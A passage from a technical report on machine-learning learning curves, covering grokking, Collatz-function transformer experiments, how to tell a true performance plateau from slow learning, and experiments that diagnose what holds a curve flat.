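The length of such a plateau depends on how the team uses its data. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a method that reuses its examples needs only about *d* to the power of half the leap, or 10,000 examples instead of a million for *h₂*. Easier intermediate targets also shorten the plateau. The product of eight inputs has a leap of 8, which would take about 10¹⁴ steps when *d* is 100. If the target also includes the product of the first four inputs, the leap falls to 4 and training takes about a million steps.

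Cagnetta and colleagues' hierarchical data have a similar threshold. With *v* symbols per level, *m* replacements per symbol and *L* levels, the correlations between strings and labels have a variance of about 1/(*v*³*m*^(L+1)), and the sampling noise in *P* examples has a variance of about 1/(*v*²*mP*). The two variances are equal at *P* = *vmᴸ*, which is where the classification error drops. For *v* = *m* = 25 and two levels, this is 15,625 examples. The drop is sharp because identifying the lowest hidden symbols makes the next level easier.

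If some strings are rarer than others, the threshold for each string is *vm*^(L−1)/*f*, where *f* is the frequency of its rule. This is the formula for rare skills, except that the structure of the data now determines how many encounters are needed. With many thresholds, the single sharp drop becomes a gradual decline.

### From memorising to generalising

Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. It usually appears in the training curve, but whether it happens depends on the size of the training set. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two mechanisms compete inside the network, one that memorises the training examples and one that applies a general rule.

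Training in these experiments includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours whichever mechanism needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but a general rule does not, since it already gives the right answer for new examples. In an invented example, if memorising needs one unit of weight per example and the rule needs 1,000 units in total, the two need the same weight at 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size.

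The theory predicts a sharp change in the learning curve if every network is trained to the end. Below a critical dataset size, networks memorise the training data and their test accuracy stays close to chance, while well above it they generalise. However, networks learn to memorise first, so a team that stops training early may see poor results even when the dataset is large enough for them to generalise.

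Varma and colleagues confirmed two further predictions. When they trained a network that had already learned the general rule on a set well below the critical size, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. With a training set close to the critical size, one network improved late in training but reached only 83% test accuracy. The theory also implies that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. The explanation fits tasks with a compact exact rule, which most photographs and texts don't have, so it may explain little about plateaus on ordinary data.

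### Learning one class of inputs at a time

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on a function with more structure than parity. The function takes an odd number and repeatedly multiplies it by 3, adds 1 and halves the result until the number is even. It then halves the number until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the first loop runs three times (11, 17, 26) and the second runs once, giving 13. The function comes from the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about where such sequences end.

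Fifty-six models each trained on about 300 million random examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. The models differed only in the base they used to read and write numbers, which ranged from 2 to 57. Their accuracy rose in steps, and the accuracy levels were about the same in every base. At each step, a model learned to handle more combinations of loop lengths almost perfectly.

| Accuracy | New combinations (runs of first loop, runs of second loop) | Share of all inputs |
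|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 25% |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 12.5% |
| 56.3% | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 12.5% and 6.3% |
| 71.9% | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 6.3%, 6.3% and 3.1% |

Accuracy was highest in bases 24, 16 and 32, at 99.7%. It ended at 37% in base 11, 25% in base 3, and between 55% and 72% in 21 of the 28 odd bases. The base matters because the last few binary digits of the starting number determine both loop lengths. Those digits can be read directly from the end of a number in base 16 or 32, but in an odd base they depend on every digit. So with the same function and the same amount of data, accuracy can plateau at 37% or hardly plateau at all, depending on the base.

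Rarity explains only part of the order. The combinations (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally common, but the models learned (2, 1) first. Charton and Narayanan also made long first loops much more common in training, which should have shortened the plateaus if rarity were the only obstacle. Instead, the odd-base models' accuracy was near zero, and most even-base models did about the same as before or worse. They conclude that the learning pattern may need the natural frequencies, at least in odd bases. One possible reason is that the models recognise the last binary digits one at a time, so learning the common combinations helps them learn the rarer ones.

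The mistakes show that the models had learned more than their accuracy suggests. In over 90% of failures, a model did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong loop length, usually the longest it had learned. In odd bases, most wrong answers were exactly two, four or eight times the correct answer.

Charton and Narayanan found a worse plateau when they simplified the question to ask only for the two loop lengths. The odd-base models got stuck at 25% accuracy by always answering (1, 1). That answer gets at least one of the two numbers right in 75% of cases, so small changes to the model bring little improvement and give training no clear direction.

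### Plateaus made by the metric

A pass-or-fail score can hide steady progress. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model's chance of getting each step right is independent of the others, and the answer counts only if every step is correct. At 90% accuracy per step, the model solves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the problems. The table shows what happens if the error per step halves with every tenfold increase in data.

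| Training examples | Accuracy per step | Problems solved | Loss for all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.00001% | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 34.9% | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |

The share of problems solved stays flat up to 1,000 examples and then rises rapidly. But the negative logarithm of the probability of a fully correct answer, shown in the last column, improves from the first row to the last with no plateau.

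In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and others suggested that the sudden new abilities reported in large language models were artefacts of how performance was measured, as Michaud and colleagues recount. Novikov makes the same point about older experiments on people. An exponential learning curve becomes S-shaped when the experimenter marks each attempt as right or wrong against a cut-off, and a better choice of scale removes the effect.

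Changing the metric does not remove every jump, however. The drops that Michaud and colleagues found on individual tokens were in the loss, which reflects partial progress, although chance may explain some of them. The breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found were also in the loss. On parity tasks, Barak and colleagues saw both the loss and the error rate stay flat, and found steady progress only by looking inside the networks. In the Collatz experiments, a score based on how close the answer is would still jump in odd bases, because a model's answers for a whole class of inputs change from exactly double the right value to the right value.

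## How can a plateau be told from slow learning?

Measurements alone can't prove that a learning curve has reached its limit. Researchers can estimate the limit if they assume a formula for the curve, but this takes a wide range of training-set sizes and often a much larger test set than they have.

### Two curves that look alike

Take two invented error curves:

$$P(n) = 0.03 + 0.4\,n^{-0.25} \qquad\qquad S(n) = 0.270\,n^{-0.142}$$

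*P* approaches a plateau at 3% error. *S* is a pure power law and keeps falling towards zero.

| Training examples | Error on *P* | Error on *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.11% | 10.12% |
| 10,000 | 7.00% | 7.30% |
| 100,000 | 5.25% | 5.26% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.26% | 3.80% |
| 10,000,000 | 3.71% | 2.74% |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the curves are never more than about 0.3 percentage points apart. On a test with 10,000 items, a measured error of 7% has a standard error of 0.26 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. At about 5.3 million examples, however, *S* drops below 3% error, which *P* never reaches.

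On a long linear axis both curves look flat, as the first worked example did, even though *S* has no floor. Plotting both error and training-set size on logarithmic axes is more useful. *S* then becomes a straight line, log *S* = log 0.270 − 0.142 log *n*, and each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by 28%. On *P* the successive cuts are 31%, 25%, 19% and 13%, so the line bends towards the horizontal. The bend is therefore the sign of a floor, and a shallow slope alone is not evidence of one. The bend is slight, though. A straight line between the points on *P* at 1,000 and 100,000 examples gives an error of 7.29% at 10,000, only 0.29 percentage points above the curve.

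Some methods for reducing the amount of training data depend on telling a plateau from slow learning. Loog and Viering describe progressive sampling, which trains on larger and larger subsets and stops when the curve becomes too flat. One version fits a power law and stops once performance is probably within a chosen distance of its limit. If that distance is one percentage point, the stopping size is 2.6 million examples on *P* and about 12 billion on *S*. A team with measurements up to 100,000 examples could justify either stopping size.

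### Estimating the floor

A good estimate starts with training-set sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, such as repeated doublings, and several training runs at each size. Using the same data splits at every size, as *LCDB 1.1* does, makes it possible to compare two sizes run by run. Near the full dataset, the spread between runs understates how much results would vary with fresh samples, because the training subsets overlap heavily. Two random subsets that each contain 90% of the data share about 90% of their examples.

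Preprocessing for each small training set must also use only the examples in that set. Many pipelines fill in missing values or rescale the input columns with statistics from the whole dataset. *LCDB 1.1* treats this as acceptable for choosing between models, but not for estimating how much data a task needs, because a team with only 1,000 examples would not have those statistics. The leak can improve results most at the smallest sizes, which would make the curve look flatter than it is.

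The team then fits two power laws, one with a floor and one without. The one with a floor always fits at least as closely, because setting its floor to zero gives the other. A closer fit is therefore weak evidence that a floor exists, so the team also needs an interval estimate of the floor's height.

With three sizes, each ten times the last, the floor has an exact solution. If the error is *E* + *cn*⁻ᵇ, the part above *E* shrinks by the same factor at each step, so the measured errors *e₁*, *e₂* and *e₃* satisfy (*e₂* − *E*)² = (*e₁* − *E*)(*e₃* − *E*). Solving for *E* gives

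$$E = \frac{e_1 e_3 - e_2^2}{e_1 + e_3 - 2e_2}$$

The first three values of *P* in the table give an estimated floor of 3%, and those of *S* give an estimate of zero. But if the middle measurement of *P* is one standard error too high, at 7.26% instead of 7.00%, the estimated floor drops to about 0.5%. If it is one standard error too low, the estimate rises to about 4.1%.

The next table shows the 95% interval for the floor of *P*, using these three sizes and counting only the noise from the test.

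| Test items | Interval for the floor |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% to 5.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% to 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6% to 3.4% |

With 10,000 items, the interval contains every floor from zero up to the lowest error measured, so the data provide no information about the floor. About 100,000 items are enough to show that *P* probably has one. Differences between training runs widen these intervals, but measuring more training-set sizes narrows them. A team that has measured many sizes can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling its runs and test items at random, refitting the formula each time, and taking the range that contains 95% of the fitted floors.

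The other check is to leave the largest training-set size out of the fit and see which formula better predicts the error measured there. The team has to leave out the largest size because both formulas can pass close to any point in the middle. With a million examples available, the team would fit both formulas to the results up to 100,000. On *P*, the formula with a floor would predict an error of 4.26% at a million examples, and the one without would predict 3.80%. That gap is 2.3 standard errors on the 10,000-item test, twice as many as at 10,000 training examples. At ten million examples it would be five. For telling the formulas apart, a wider range of sizes often helps more than greater precision at each size.

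### Is the test large enough to show the next gain?

A doubling of the data that doesn't measurably improve the score is little evidence of a plateau unless the test could have detected the expected gain, though teams often conclude from it that the curve is flat. For example, doubling from 100,000 examples lowers the error by 0.36 points on *P* and 0.49 on *S*.

The chance that a test detects a real gain is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that the larger training set gives a model that fixes a share *f* of the test items and breaks a share *g*, so the gain is *d* = *f* − *g*. If both models take the same test, the number of items needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is about

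$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,(f+g)}{d^2}$$

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. If the models take separate tests, *f* + *g* is replaced by *e₁*(1 − *e₁*) + *e₂*(1 − *e₂*), where *e₁* and *e₂* are their error rates. The table applies both formulas to *P*, assuming that the paired models differ on 1.5% of the items.

| Examples before doubling | Gain (points) | Items for each model, separate tests | Items, same test |
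|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 24,000 | 2,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 | 59,000 | 9,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 155,000 | 29,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.11 | 430,000 | 92,000 |

A team with 10,000 test items would probably miss the gain from doubling a million training examples, even if it gave both models the same test, though *P* is still 1.3 points above its floor. How many items a shared test saves depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If they differ on 3% of the items instead of 1.5%, the numbers in the last column double, and if their mistakes are unrelated, a shared test saves none.

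A larger test does not remove the variation between training runs. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs, which is plausible for a small network, detecting a gain of 0.36 points takes about 11 runs at each training-set size.

The same calculation can support a claim that a curve has flattened. Suppose a team doubles its data from 100,000 to 200,000 examples and measures a gain of 0.10 points on 10,000 shared items, with the two models differing on 1.5% of them. The standard error of the gain is 0.12 points, so its 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.34. This interval excludes the gains that *P* and *S* predict, so the curve is flatter than either, but it does not rule out a continuing gain of 0.2 points per doubling. A claim of a plateau should therefore be reported with the largest gain that is still consistent with the data.

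### How well do extrapolations work?

In studies, extrapolated learning curves have been much too high in some cases and much too low in others. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, trained image networks on small parts of well-known datasets, fitted several formulas to the scores, and compared the predictions with the scores after training on larger parts. The formulas included a power law with a constant and an arctangent curve, both of which level off.

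With 10% of the ImageNet photographs, the power law predicted the accuracy from training on larger subsets with a root-mean-square error of 24 percentage points. The error was 10 points with 20% of the photographs and 5 points with 50%. The arctangent curve's errors were much smaller, at 3.2, 2.4 and 0.7 points.

The arctangent curve was nevertheless the worse guide to how much data to collect. Reaching 67% accuracy took about 900,000 images, but starting from 10% of the data, the curve overestimated this at about 4.5 million. The power law tended to underestimate. For five of the six datasets with these results, a single round of collection based on it could stop at only 43% to 58% of the data needed, depending on the target score.

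Because the curve is nearly flat, a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the predicted data requirement. On *P* at 100,000 examples, an error of 0.36 points corresponds to a factor of two in data. At ten million examples, the same error corresponds to a factor of 16. The closer a curve is to its plateau, the less reliable any estimate of the data needed for a given improvement is.

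Mahmood and colleagues found that the power law did better if the team collected data in up to five rounds, refitting after each, and aimed slightly above its real target. They set this margin by simulating the process on another dataset. With the optimistic formulas, the team then collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. The team can also fit many formulas and use the lowest and highest estimates as a range. For image classification, the range contained the right answer more than 80% of the time, but it can be very wide. For detecting objects in three dimensions around a car, it ran from about half to about 30 times the data needed.

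In a later study, *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) found that the power law usually overestimated how much data was needed. They took networks already trained on a large image collection and trained them further on 16 classification datasets. They fitted the power law to the results, using one to five examples per class for most datasets, and estimated how much data the network would need to match the score it reached with 90% of the full dataset. On six datasets, the estimate was more than nine times the amount needed, and on three of those it was over a thousand times the amount. On four datasets, the estimate was too low.

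An estimate in the thousands can be a false plateau. If the fitted floor is above the target error, the formula implies that no amount of data will be enough, even though the network reached the target on the full dataset. This happens because, on logarithmic axes, the error falls slowly over the first few examples per class and then more steeply along a straight line. A formula fitted to the slow start therefore predicts too little improvement.

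Jain and colleagues replaced the power law with a formula that curves at first and then becomes a straight line. A second model, trained on learning curves from other datasets, predicts where the straight part begins. The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, on training sets larger than those used for the fit.

| Data used for the fit | Power law | Two-part formula |
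|---|---|---|
| A few examples per class | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Up to 30% of the dataset | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Up to 50% of the dataset | 1.4 | 0.8 |

They also limited each round of collection to a size at which the prediction was still fairly certain. With up to five rounds, they collected on average at most 3.7 times the data needed on any dataset.

The starting point of each fit helps explain why the errors in these studies go in opposite directions. Mahmood and colleagues mostly fitted curves starting from thousands of examples, while Jain and colleagues mostly fitted the slow improvement at the start of the curve. Experimental details also matter. On CIFAR-10, the power law's error was 39 points for Mahmood and colleagues and 0.9 for Jain and colleagues, who followed a similar design but chose different subsets and trained the networks differently.

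Neither study tested whether a formula can recognise a real plateau. Jain and colleagues saw no saturation in any of their datasets, and Mahmood and colleagues tested predictions only within the datasets they had. Jain and colleagues report that, for most datasets with few examples, a power law without a floor predicted at least as well as one with a floor. This fits the calculation above, in which a few noisy points could not determine the floor.

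Fitted curves are least useful when the real curve is irregular. *LCDB 1.1* found that the usual formulas fit curves with peaks or dips significantly worse than other curves. It also cites earlier work in which choosing the method with the best score at the last measured size often did as well as extrapolating. No fit can predict the end of an intermediate plateau, because the flat stretch gives no sign of the improvement that follows.

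### What no method can guarantee

Telling a plateau from slow learning is hard partly for mathematical reasons. Mathematicians have proved that no learning method has a guaranteed rate of improvement that holds for every task, and that no formula for estimating the lowest possible error is sure to be close after any given number of examples.

A task might have a trillion equally common situations, each needing the answer "yes" or "no". In the random version, a new coin flip decides the label every time a situation comes up, so the irreducible error is 50%. In the fixed version, each situation's label was decided by a single coin flip and never changes, so a perfect predictor exists and the irreducible error is zero. A dataset of 10,000 examples almost never contains the same situation twice, and without repeats the two versions produce the same datasets with the same probabilities. Any estimate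 of the irreducible error that is right for one version is therefore 50 points off for the other. Both learning curves are flat at 50% at this size, but only the random version has reached a true plateau, because the fixed version's error starts to fall once the number of examples approaches a trillion.

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved a stronger result in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*. It covers any method of estimating the irreducible error from *n* labelled examples, and any sequence of positive numbers *a₁*, *a₂*, … that shrinks to zero, however slowly. For each such pair, there is a single distribution of examples for which the expected error of the estimate is at least *aₙ* at infinitely many sizes *n*. Similarly, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) report in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* that, when predicting quantities, no estimate of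 the lowest squared error converges fast for all distributions.

Learning has a similar limit. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that for any method of learning yes-or-no answers, any irreducible error *R\** between 0 and ½, and any positive sequence *aₙ* that shrinks to zero, some distribution with that irreducible error makes the method's error exceed *R\** + *aₙ* at infinitely many training-set sizes *n*. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that the distribution is the same for all *n*, so the theorem describes a single learning curve on a fixed task.

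The counting model from earlier in the report shows how this can happen, here with an irreducible error of zero. Suppose that the situations beyond the *k* most common ones have a total probability of

$$T(k) = \frac{1}{1 + \log_{10}(k+1)}$$

and that coin flips fixed every label in advance. A training set of *n* examples shows at most *n* different situations, so the share still unseen is at least *T(n)*. Whatever the learner does, it can only guess on those, and on average over the possible labellings it gets half of them wrong. After a million examples the unseen share is at least 14% and the expected error at least 7%. After a trillion, the error is still at least 3.8%. Replacing the logarithm with a function that grows more slowly makes the curve slower still.

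Learning can still succeed despite these theorems. According to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), some simple methods approach the irreducible error on every distribution as the data grow without limit, but none does so at a rate anyone can specify in advance.

### Three speeds

The outlook is better if the right answer belongs to a known set of rules. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, studied yes-or-no tasks in which some rule in the set has an error of zero or as close to zero as one likes. For any set of at least three rules, they proved, the best possible learning curve has one of three speeds:

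- exponential, like *e*⁻ⁿ
- linear, like 1/*n*
- arbitrarily slow.

With any finite set of rules, a learner's error can fall exponentially as the number of training examples grows. A rule with an error of at least *ε* agrees with all *n* training examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If there are 1,000 rules and every wrong one has an error of at least 1%, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is at most 4.3% after 1,000 examples and about two in a million after 2,000.

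The set of rules that answer "yes" when a number exceeds some threshold can be learned at a linear rate. The examples only narrow the threshold to somewhere between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes", and this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. If the set instead contains every possible rule on such inputs, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

Even an exponential rate isn't enough for a team to predict when it will reach the plateau. Bousquet and colleagues allow the constants in the rate to depend on the distribution, which the learner does not know. If the smallest error among the wrong rules is 0.01% instead of 1%, the learner needs about 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

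*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to tasks in which no rule in the set is perfect, for example because the labels are noisy. Hanneke and Moran find that the gap between the learner's error and that of the best rule in the set can shrink at four rates: exponential, slightly slower than exponential, faster than *n*^(−1/2), and arbitrarily slow.

Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, all of which mean slower learning than *n*^(−1/2). The comparison is loose, because they let their networks grow with the data and did not always measure yes-or-no errors. If it holds, those curves belong to the arbitrarily slow case, come from a method that is not the best possible, or have not yet reached their final speed. We cannot tell which from the theory, since it does not give the training-set size at which the final speed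 begins.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Devroye concluded that any result on how fast a method approaches the irreducible error must assume something about the data distribution. Several assumptions make it possible to tell a plateau from slow learning, but each has a drawback.

One is to limit the model class, which bounds the estimation error but leaves the approximation error unknown. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the threshold rules above. If a class with VC dimension *V* contains a perfect rule, the best worst-case error is roughly *V*/*n*. With noisy labels, the error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by roughly √(*V*/*n*) at worst. For *V* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the noisy bound is about one percentage point, so if such a model has an error of 5.25%, more data could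 remove only about a fifth of it. For a large neural network, *V* usually exceeds the number of examples, which makes the bound useless.

Another assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers, which rules out tasks like the trillion coin flips. Devroye and colleagues discuss two estimators of the lowest squared error for cases where the average answer changes no faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. The drawback is that the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of values in each input. If each value lies between 0 and 1 and the team wants an example in every cell of width 0.1, inputs with two values require at least 100 examples and inputs with 20 values require at least 10²⁰.

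A team can also collect better information than single labels, such as people's stated probabilities, which the soft-label estimator uses. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply then, because the probabilities show directly whether a situation is ambiguous. In the trillion-situation task, a few people who knew the process could answer "50%" in the random version and "certain" in the fixed one.

Most researchers assume that the curve follows a particular formula, such as a power law plus a constant, and the intervals in the tables above all depend on this assumption. If the true curve has a long, slowly falling tail, the fitted "floor" is only the level that the tail has reached so far. A good fit over the measured range is evidence that the formula will hold a little further, perhaps for another doubling or two of the data, but it is much weaker evidence about the limit.

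A correct fit would still leave the cause of the floor open. In Novikov's full version of the counting model, a learner that meets a situation it has not mastered masters it with probability *w*, and one that meets a situation it has mastered forgets it with probability *u*. The share of cases it handles correctly then approaches *w*/(*w* + *u*). With *w* = 0.97 and *u* = 0.03, the error is

$$0.03 + 0.97\,x(n)$$

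where *x(n)* is the unseen share for a learner that never forgets. Now take a learner that does never forget, but whose test has 3% of its yes-or-no labels flipped at random. If it errs on every unseen case, its measured error is 0.03 + 0.94 *x(n)*. If the situations' frequencies fall as *k*^(−4/3), both curves have a floor of 3% and an exponent of 0.25, like *P*. No fit could separate them, because the factor in front of *x(n)* is one of the numbers that the fit is free to choose. One team needs a learner that forgets less and the other needs a corrected test, and to find out which it is, a team has to change the model or the data and measure again.

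## Which experiments show what is holding a curve flat?

To find out what is holding a learning curve flat, a team has to change one thing at a time and see whether the error falls, because the shape of the curve alone rarely shows the cause.

The table shows what to expect from each experiment if the cause at the top of the column is the only one.

| Experiment | Inputs lack information | Test labels are wrong | Model is too limited | Training falls short | Data are repetitive or from the wrong source |
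|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the model | no gain | no gain | error falls | may fall | little gain |
| Train longer or retune | no gain | no gain | little gain | error falls | little gain |
| Compare training and test error | both high, unless the model memorises | test error higher, unless training labels share the faults | both high and close | both high and close | training error low, error on new sources high |
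| Relabel a sample of errors | experts can't decide | experts side with the model | experts side with the label | experts side with the label | experts side with the label |
| Add an input | error falls | no gain | may fall | may fall | little gain |
| Add examples from new sources | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain | error falls |
| Change the architecture | no gain | no gain | error falls | may fall | may fall |

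An experiment that lowers the error is stronger evidence about what causes a plateau than one that leaves the error unchanged, because two causes can act together. For example, a larger model may not help until the team also retunes its settings or collects more varied data.

Limited training time can hide the benefit of more data. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) increased the data but kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model made fewer passes over each example, and the loss did not fall steadily. The paper concludes that a fair test needs matched training budgets. Noisy labels can also make extra data look useless. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) studies models that grade each step of a worked solution, and finds that training on random subsets of 3.17 million graded steps worked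 almost as well as training on the whole set. It argues that noisy grades make each training update unreliable, which limits the model more than the amount of data does.

### Training error and test error

Comparing training error with test error costs almost nothing and shows how much more data of the same kind could help. Let *f* again be the best rule in the model class and *f̂ₙ* the rule that fits the *n* training examples best. Writing *R̂ₙ* for the average loss on those examples,

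$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_n(\hat f_n)\big] \;\le\; R(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f_n)\big]$$

The left inequality holds because *f̂ₙ* fits the training set at least as well as *f* does, and the average training loss of *f* equals its true risk. The right inequality holds because no rule in the class beats *f* on new data. The limit of the learning curve therefore lies between the training error and the test error.

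This is only a guide for most classifiers, because they minimise a substitute for the error rate. If training doesn't reach the best fit, the training error is too high, and better training could lower the limit below that error.

### Tasks whose labels follow a rule

Researchers can rule out irreducible error and wrong labels by choosing a task in which a program computes the labels from the input alone, such as parity or multiplication. Any plateau must then come from the learner, its training or its data. Researchers can also add a ceiling of known height by flipping a fixed share of the labels at random, as *TESLA* (2026) does with parity.

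Multi-digit multiplication is an example. Transformers trained in the usual way fail at it, although each problem has only one correct answer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to multiply through a different training procedure, which taught it to do the intermediate steps without writing them down. This model had learned how each digit of the answer depends on distant digits of the input. The usual training therefore fails even though weights that solve the task exist.

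*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) arranges the products of the digits in a two-dimensional grid, so that each step needs only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters is then enough to do the multiplication. The paper changed both the representation and the architecture, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Nobody knows the rule behind most real data, but researchers can estimate the lowest possible error instead. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) compares a model's error on sequences with an estimated minimum. A large gap suggests that the model is limiting performance, while a small gap suggests that the remaining error comes from randomness in the data. The method gave the right answer on artificial sequences whose true minimum was known, but on real sequences it depends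 on assumptions about the data.

### A hypothetical diagnosis

Suppose a classifier has a test error of 10% when trained on 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 examples, and a training error of 9.5% at the largest size. The test set has 10,000 items. These numbers are invented.

The half-point gap between training and test error means that more examples of the same kind would probably lower test error by at most half a point. The gap does not show whether the remaining error comes from the task, the labels, the model or its training.

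The team then trains a larger model on the same 200,000 examples. Its training error is 2% and its test error 8%, so the old plateau was above the lowest error possible on the task. The small model may have been unable to represent a rule this accurate, or training may have failed to find one. Training the small model for longer would help show which, though a team that can afford the larger model doesn't need to know why the small one fell short.

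The larger model also has a six-point gap between training and test error, so more data might help again. The team can't tell from the old learning curve, so it needs to measure a new one.

Next, experts relabel the 800 test items that the larger model got wrong and find that the test label was incorrect for 320 of them (40%). Those incorrect labels account for 3.2 points of the measured error, so even a perfect model would score at most 96.8% on this test. The other 480 were real mistakes by the model, so its true error is at least 4.8%.

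The true error could be higher, because the model may have repeated some of the labellers' mistakes, and those answers would have been scored as correct. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the other 9,200 items. If 1% of them have a wrong label that the model reproduced, the true error is 5.7%.

Counting the label errors in a benchmark may not show how much they lower a model's measured accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The new labels raised the accuracy of supervised models by at most 1.2%, but that of multimodal language models by 5–6%. The supervised models had probably learned some of the same mistakes from ImageNet's training labels.

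The hypothetical training set probably has wrong labels too. If at least 3.2% of them are wrong, a model that had learned only the true rule would have a training error of at least 3.2%. The larger model's training error is 2%, so in that case it must have memorised some of the wrong labels. A reasonable next step is therefore to correct the training labels and measure the curve again. If it is still flat, the team should test on new sources and ask experts whether they can answer correctly from the inputs alone.

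An audit can also rule out label errors as the main cause of a plateau. *TamilEOT* (2026) trains models to detect when a speaker on the telephone has finished talking. It estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right, based on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, while its best model scores 86.13%. Even if that estimate is far off, most of the 11-point gap would have other causes.

### The object detectors that seemed to saturate

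In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) went through most of these steps on real data to find out whether the object detectors of the time would keep improving with more examples. These detectors slid a template over an image and scored how well the edges at each position matched it. To cover different viewpoints, a detector could use several templates and take the best match. Neural networks have since replaced this design.

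Zhu and colleagues collected 50,772 images with 81,075 labelled objects in 11 categories, compared with 4,609 images and 6,167 objects in those categories in the standard set, PASCAL 2010. To check that the new images were comparable, they showed a person pairs of horses, one from each set, and asked which was the better example. The person chose the horse from the new set 51% of the time. They also had every horse labelled twice and trained only on boxes that agreed, which made no significant difference. Neither the source of the data nor careless labelling seemed to explain their later results, at least for horses.

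Zhu and colleagues first found that more training data made a face detector worse, because they had fixed the setting that balances fitting the examples against keeping the weights small. The total penalty for misfits grows with the number of examples, so the fixed setting allowed more overfitting as the data grew. When they chose the setting again for each training-set size, more data helped.

The mix of examples also mattered. A single template trained only on frontal faces outperformed one trained on the same faces plus all the side views. On the full training set, the template trained on everything had a lower loss (1.29 against 3.48) but made more classification errors (900 against 470). The loss grows with how wrong a score is, so a few unusual faces can distort the whole template.

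With these problems fixed, performance still levelled off at around 100 examples per template and 10 templates. The curves for all 11 categories looked saturated on a linear axis but rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic one. Extending the steepest line, for motorbikes, suggested that a score of 95% would take 10¹² examples. This extrapolation is too long to be a forecast, and 95% may be impossible with these features, but it shows how little each extra example helped.

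Zhu and colleagues then kept the same edge features but replaced the model's separate rigid templates with templates built from shared parts, such as an eye or a wheel. In some versions, the parts could also move into arrangements absent from the training images. The scores below are average precision, which is 100% for a detector that finds every object without false alarms.

| Detector | Faces | Buses |
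|---|---|---|
| Separate rigid templates | 76% | 56% |
| Shared parts, arrangements seen in training | 78.5% | 64% |
| Shared parts, new arrangements allowed | 79% | 63% |
| Shared parts, seen arrangements, labelled facial landmarks | 85% | not tested |
| Shared parts, new arrangements, labelled facial landmarks | 91% | not tested |

The best face detector reached 91% with fewer than 200 faces, while the rigid templates reached 76% with 900. By extrapolation, the rigid templates would have needed 10¹⁰ faces to match it, so the features were not what limited them. This gap overstates the effect of the model, though, because the best detectors also learned from landmarks that people had marked on each face. In comparisons without landmarks, the gains were 3 points for faces and 7 or 8 for buses.

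### Two plateaus re-examined in 2026

In word sense disambiguation, a program decides which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Supervised systems scored between about 79% and 83% on the standard English test for years, which made the architecture look like the limit. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training labels were holding scores down. They used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, to relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, the usual training set, and 21.3% of the new labels differed from the originals. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels, changing nothing else, and built a newer system, LENS, which they trained on both sets of labels.

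| System | Standard test, old training labels | Standard test, new training labels | Corrected test, old training labels | Corrected test, new training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |
| LENS | 80.8% | 83.6% | 82.1% | 87.4% |

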